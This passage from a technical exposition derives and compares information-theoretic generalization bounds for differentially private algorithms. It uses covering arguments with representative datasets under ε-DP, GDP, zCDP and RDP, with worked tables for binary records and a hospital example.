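The bound does not require the algorithm to be private. For binary records and a loss in [0,1], the error bound is 0.059 at N = 1,000 and 0.021 at N = 10,000, even if the algorithm publishes the exact count.

The entropy of the counts is a tighter upper bound on I(S;W). Most counts lie close to their expected values, so the entropy grows only like (K/2) log N. For 1,000 binary records, the entropy is at most 4.18, compared with log 1,001 = 6.91, and the error bound falls from 0.059 to 0.046. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues mention this improvement in a remark but prefer the simpler formula.

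### A grid of representatives

A private algorithm needs fewer representatives because it produces similar outputs on similar datasets. We divide the range from 0 to N of each of the K free counts into t equal intervals. This produces t^K cells, and we pick one dataset from each cell that contains at least one.

Two datasets in the same cell differ by at most N/t in each free count, and therefore by at most KN/t in the last count. Changing one record lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the distance between two datasets is half the sum of the differences in their counts. For two datasets in the same cell, this distance is at most KN/t.

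Under ε-DP, group privacy bounds the KL divergence at that distance by εKN/t, so

KL(P_s‖Q) ≤ KεN/t + K log t.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = εN, where each interval has length 1/ε. A slightly looser formula also covers the case εN < 1:

I(S;W) ≤ K log(1 + eεN) for ε ≤ 1.

This improves on K log(N+1) only for ε below about 1/e, or 0.37.

Under μ-GDP, the KL divergence at distance k is at most k²μ²/2. The best t is √K · μN, and the bound becomes

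I(S;W) ≤ (K/2) log(1 + eKμ²N²) for μ ≤ 1/√K.

For large N, the two formulas nearly agree when μ = ε/√K. With 101 possible values, a GDP algorithm needs μ = 0.01 to match the bound for ε = 0.1. When K is large, representatives can be far from the datasets they represent, and at such distances the quadratic GDP bound on the KL divergence is much weaker than the linear bound for ε-DP. With two or three possible values, the quadratic bound is better. It also holds under ε-DP, so one can use the GDP formula with ε in place of μ.

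For the noisy average of 1,000 binary records, μ is 0.1 and the GDP formula gives I(S;W) ≤ 5.1. The resulting grid bound on the error is 0.0505, slightly above the one-record bound of 0.05. With 10,000 records and the noise reduced to 0.001 to keep μ at 0.1, the grid bound falls to 0.019 while the one-record bound stays at 0.05. At this μ, the grid bound becomes the smaller one just above 1,000 records. If the noise stays at 0.01 with 10,000 records, μ falls to 0.01 and the one-record bound falls to 0.005, well below the grid bound of 0.016.

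Most of the improvement at 10,000 records does not come from privacy. Counting all datasets already gives a bound of 0.021, and using the entropy gives 0.016. For binary records, the GDP grid formula is never the best of the three bounds, because the entropy bound is lower when μ exceeds roughly 1.25/√N and the one-record bound is lower otherwise.

### Covering only the typical datasets

The grid spends most of its representatives on datasets that practically never occur. Among 1,000 fair coin flips, a count below 400 is extremely unlikely. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues therefore also cover only the typical datasets, in which every count is within √(N log N) of its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, all other datasets together have probability at most 2|𝒵|/N². For ε ≤ 2, this gives

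I(S;W) ≤ |𝒵| log(1 + eε√(N log N)) + 2|𝒵|ε/N,

and for μ ≤ 2/√|𝒵|,

I(S;W) ≤ (|𝒵|/2) log(1 + e|𝒵|μ²N log N) + |𝒵|μ².

The last term in each formula accounts for the atypical datasets. Replacing N with √(N log N) inside the logarithm roughly halves the growth per count. However, the proof puts a grid on all |𝒵| counts instead of the K free ones. For binary records this cancels the benefit, and the bound on the mutual information of the noisy average rises from 5.1 to 5.95.

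A cover made for binary records avoids the extra dimension. At N = 1,000, at most 167 counts are typical. With eight representatives spaced 21 apart, every typical count is within 10 of a representative. At that distance, the KL divergence of a 0.1-GDP algorithm is at most 0.5. The mutual information is then at most 0.5 + log 8 + 0.01 = 2.59, and the error bound is 0.036.

At this sample size, a single representative gives an even better bound. If the representative is the dataset with exactly the expected number of ones, its squared distance from a random dataset averages at most about N/4, so the average KL divergence is at most about μ²N/8 = 1.25. This is a quarter of the chain rule's bound, and it lowers the error bound to 0.025. The advantage requires a small 𝒵, because with |𝒵| values the factor 1/8 becomes (|𝒵| − 1)/8, which is no better than the chain rule's 1/2 once |𝒵| ≥ 5.

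The table collects the error bounds for the noisy average with binary records and μ = 0.1.

| Basis of the bound | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One changed record | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Single representative | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Grid over all datasets | 0.0505 | 0.019 |
| Representatives for typical counts only | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| Number of datasets, no privacy | 0.059 | 0.021 |
| Entropy of the count, no privacy | 0.046 | 0.016 |
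| Actual mutual information, fair coin flips | 0.018 | 0.009 |

With 10,000 records, covering the typical counts gives the best bound that holds for every 0.1-GDP algorithm. Accounting for privacy makes this bound about 15% lower than the bound from entropy alone.

### A hospital with 100 kinds of records

The numerical comparison in the 2021 paper uses an example in which doctors want to predict whether an intensive-care patient will survive a certain time after a change of treatment. They group each measurement into ranges, such as five intervals of blood pressure, so that a record (the measurements together with the outcome) takes one of 100 values. They train a model with an ε-DP method such as private logistic regression.

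With ε = 0.6, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues find that one-record bounds are better for small datasets and covering bounds for large ones. At N = 5,000, covering is better unless ε is very small. When they vary the number of possible records instead, covering helps only if that number is small. The formulas give these bounds on the expected generalization error for N = 5,000 and |𝒵| = 100:

| Basis of the bound | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.6 |
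|---|---|---|
| One changed record, ε/2 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Simple grid | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grid without impossible cells | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Typical datasets | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Refined number of datasets, no privacy | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Entropy of the counts, no privacy | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The third row uses a refinement from the same paper. The free counts cannot add up to more than N, so many cells of the grid contain no dataset, and the refined bound leaves them out:

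I(S;W) ≤ K log(1 + 2εN/K) + K log(e²/2) − ½ log(2πK) for 1/N < ε ≤ 1.

The refined count without privacy has the same form, except that K log(1 + N/K) + K replaces the first two terms. The reduction is considerable when 𝒵 is large.

At ε = 0.6, covering beats the one-record bound, as the paper reports, but counting the datasets gives an even tighter bound and requires no privacy. At ε = 0.1, the one-record bound is much tighter than the others. With these values of N and |𝒵|, the private grid does not beat both alternatives at any ε.

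Covering has another advantage, however, because it bounds KL(P_s‖Q) for every dataset s, whereas the chain rule bounds only an average. In their 2024 monograph, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues combine this with a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of guarantee that holds with high probability over the draw of the dataset. With probability at least 1 − β,

kl(training loss‖population loss) ≤ [KL(P_s‖Q) + log(ξ/β)] / N.

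Both losses are averages over the algorithm's randomness, kl is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions whose probabilities of yes are these losses, and ξ is a constant that grows like √N. Suppose the hospital's model is 0.1-DP and errs on 5% of its 5,000 training records. The refined grid gives KL(P_s‖Q) ≤ 364, so with 95% probability the error rate on new patients is at most about 18%. Without privacy these bounds are 486 and about 21%, and the one-record bound cannot provide the same improvement.

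### Overlapping representatives

The mixture lemma is wasteful for private algorithms. It keeps only the nearest representative and ignores the rest of the mixture, although neighbouring representatives produce many of the same outputs. Liu and colleagues sharpened it in 2026. Under ε-DP, the density of P_(s_b) is at least e^(−εd) times that of P_(s_i), where d is the distance between the two datasets. Every representative therefore helps to cover s:

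KL(P_s‖Q) ≤ KL(P_s‖P_(s_i)) + log R − log Σ_b e^(−ε·d(s_b, s_i)).

The term b = i contributes 1 to the sum, so the new bound is never worse than the old one.

In their theorems, Liu and colleagues keep only one more term of the sum, which lowers the bound by at most log 2. They also search for the best whole number t and count the cells around typical datasets more carefully. Once K counts are fixed to within a cell, the last count can fall in at most |𝒵| cells because the counts sum to N, which reduces the number of cells from t^|𝒵| to at most |𝒵| · t^K.

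For binary records, we can use the whole sum. If every count from 0 to N is a representative, then s represents itself and the KL term is zero. The sum is smallest at the ends of the range, where it is close to 1/(1 − e^(−ε)), so the bound becomes about log((N+1)(1 − e^(−ε))). This is nearly log(εN), without the factor e that the grid adds. Restricting the representatives to typical counts lowers the bound further. The table compares these versions for a 0.1-DP algorithm with 1,000 binary records.

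| Version | Bound on I(S;W) | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, 2021 | 5.61 | 0.053 |
| Grid, 2026 | 5.29 | 0.051 |
| Typical datasets, 2021 | 6.32 | 0.056 |
| Typical datasets, 2026 | 4.19 | 0.046 |
| Whole sum, all counts | 4.56 | 0.048 |
| Whole sum, typical counts | 2.77 | 0.037 |

The largest published improvement, from 6.32 to 4.19, comes mainly from the better count of cells. The last two rows support Liu and colleagues' remark that a better mixture could still tighten their results.

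They also plot a case with 10 million records and a million possible values, as in logs of search queries, and report that optimizing t improves the error bound substantially only for small ε. At ε = 0.001, it lowers the bound from 0.26 to 0.17. The one-record bound is 0.0005, much smaller than both, so neither version is useful in that case.

### Maximal leakage

The same covers also bound maximal leakage 𝓛. For a loss in [0,1], the probability of a generalization gap above η is at most 2 · exp(𝓛 − 2Nη²), so a bound on 𝓛 also bounds this probability. Since 𝓛 never exceeds the logarithm of the number of different inputs, Liu and colleagues obtain 𝓛 ≤ K log(N+1) for any algorithm that ignores the order of the records.

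For ε-DP algorithms they use the grid. Each probability P_s(w) is at most e^(εKN/t) times the largest probability that any representative gives to w. Summing over all outputs w gives at most e^(εKN/t) · t^K, and optimizing t leads to

𝓛 ≤ K log(e(Nε + 1)) for 1/N < ε ≤ 1.

For 1,000 binary records and ε = 0.1, the earlier bound Nε is 100, which is too weak to give a useful limit on the probability of a gap of 0.1. The new bound is 5.6, which limits that probability to about 0.000001. Without privacy the limit is about 0.000004, so most of the guarantee again comes from the small number of datasets. The whole-sum bound of 4.56 also applies to 𝓛, because it limits P_s(w)/Q(w) for every output, and it lowers the limit on the probability to about 0.0000004.

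With |𝒵| = 100 possible values and N = 5,000 records, the private formula gives 714 at ε = 0.1, and the simple bound Nε gives 500. The refined count without privacy gives 485. For this N and |𝒵|, the private formula is not the smallest of the three at any ε. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the leakage bound with their better grids and to treat Gaussian and other variants of differential privacy.

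### Extending the bounds to zCDP

The covering argument uses privacy only to bound the KL divergence at distance k. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that any such bound would work and name RDP as an example, but they don't carry out the calculation.

For ρ-zCDP it is immediate. The KL divergence at distance k is at most k²ρ, which equals the GDP bound k²μ²/2 when μ² = 2ρ. Every GDP formula above therefore holds with this substitution. The grid gives

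I(S;W) ≤ (K/2) log(1 + 2eKρN²) for ρ ≤ 1/(2K).

For the noisy average, ρ is 0.005 and all the numbers stay the same. zCDP is the weaker guarantee, but knowing the mechanism's exact μ would not improve the bound, because the proof uses only the KL divergence.

### A guarantee at a single order

A single (α, ε)-RDP guarantee limits how far apart the representatives can be. The recursion for group privacy bounds the KL divergence by (e−1) · (α−1) · ε, or about 1.72 · (α−1) · ε, at distances up to α − 1. Beyond that, the bound grows exponentially. A natural choice is therefore a grid whose cells have radius KN/t of about α − 1. Ignoring the rounding of t, this gives

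I(S;W) ≤ 1.72 · (α−1) · ε + K log(KN/(α−1)).

Comparing this with K log(N+1) shows that the guarantee can help only if α − 1 exceeds K, that is, if α is above roughly |𝒵|. This is because even a cell that merges two adjacent values of each count can contain datasets at distance K, where the KL bound is very large if K is much larger than α − 1. A very small ε allows a larger radius, but only by a factor of about log(1/ε), because the bound grows exponentially with distance.

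Other covers could reduce the bound at lower orders, but only slightly. A count vector has at most |𝒵| · K neighbours at distance 1, so with 100 possible values one representative covers at most 9,901 datasets within that distance, including itself. This reduces the bound by at most log 9,901 ≈ 9.2, whereas the bound without privacy is 486 at N = 5,000.

For binary records, order 16 is more than enough. Suppose the analyst knows only that the noisy average is (16, 0.08)-RDP. When N = 1,000, every count is within 8 of one of 59 representatives, and the recursion gives a KL divergence of at most 0.81 at that distance. The mutual information is therefore at most 0.81 + log 59 = 4.89, and the error bound is 0.049. The best one-record bound from the same guarantee was 0.07. When N = 10,000, the same guarantee gives a covering bound of 0.019.

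An imprecise KL bound loosens the error bound less in the covering argument than in the one-record argument, where doubling the KL bound raises the error bound by 41% at every sample size. In the covering argument, the analyst can compensate by moving the representatives closer together, which adds only a logarithmic term. At N = 1,000, the error bound is 0.049 with the recursion and would be 0.056 with Mironov's doubling, which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues refer to instead.

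At a single order, the restriction to typical datasets needs an adjustment. The proof multiplies the small probability of an atypical dataset by the largest possible KL divergence, which the recursion allows to be extremely large at a distance of several hundred records. Giving 1% of the weight in Q to an even mixture over all datasets limits the KL divergence of any dataset to log(100 · (N+1)), which is 11.5 for N = 1,000, and adds only 0.01 to the bound for typical datasets. Ten representatives then suffice, and the error bound falls to 0.040. At N = 10,000, it is 0.015.

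### Orders below one and (ε, δ)-DP

Mixing in all datasets also helps when the KL divergence between neighbours is infinite. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) considers several measures of the dependence between S and W under (ε, δ)-DP with δ > 0. Of these, only the E_γ divergence, the largest value of P(A) − γQ(A) over all events A, has an explicit, finite and non-trivial bound in terms of ε and δ. Mutual information is not bounded by ε and δ alone, but it is always finite when 𝒵 is finite, and a limit on total variation distance can lower the bound.

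Let T be the number of all datasets and R the number of representatives, and give each of the two mixtures half of the weight in Q. Suppose the total variation distance from P_s to the nearest representative's output distribution P_(s_i) is at most τ. Then log(P_s/Q) is at most log(2R) plus the smaller of log(P_s/P_(s_i)) and log(T/R). Outputs that are more than twice as likely under P_s as under P_(s_i) have probability at most 2τ under P_s. Hence

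KL(P_s‖Q) ≤ log(4R) + 2τ · log(T/R).

An RDP-type guarantee of order below one bounds τ through the generalized Pinsker inequality and the triangle inequality. So although the 2021 remark about orders below one is wrong about the KL divergence between neighbours, it holds for the mutual information of algorithms that ignore the order of their samples, on finite data.

The gain is small in the example of uniform noise. For 1,000 binary records, 91 representatives cover all counts within a distance of 5, where τ is 0.144. The bound on the mutual information is 6.59, compared with 6.91 from counting alone. If the analyst knows only the divergence of order 1/2, the bound on τ is so loose that the gain disappears.

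### Large and continuous data

All bounds that depend on |𝒵| become useless when there are many possible records, and |𝒵| grows quickly with the number of measurements. If the hospital records five measurements, each in one of five ranges, and a yes-or-no outcome, there are 6,250 possible records. With 5,000 patients, the refined count without privacy then gives an error bound of 0.996, and the refined private grid at ε = 0.6 gives more than 1. For countably infinite or continuous data, these bounds are infinite.

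Coarser ranges reduce |𝒵|, but the guarantee then applies only to an algorithm that receives the data in this coarse form. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues suggest two alternatives. The first is a form of typicality that also works for continuous variables. The second is the randomized-subsample setting, where representatives would cover the possible outcomes of the coin flips instead of the datasets, so the bound would not depend on |𝒵|.
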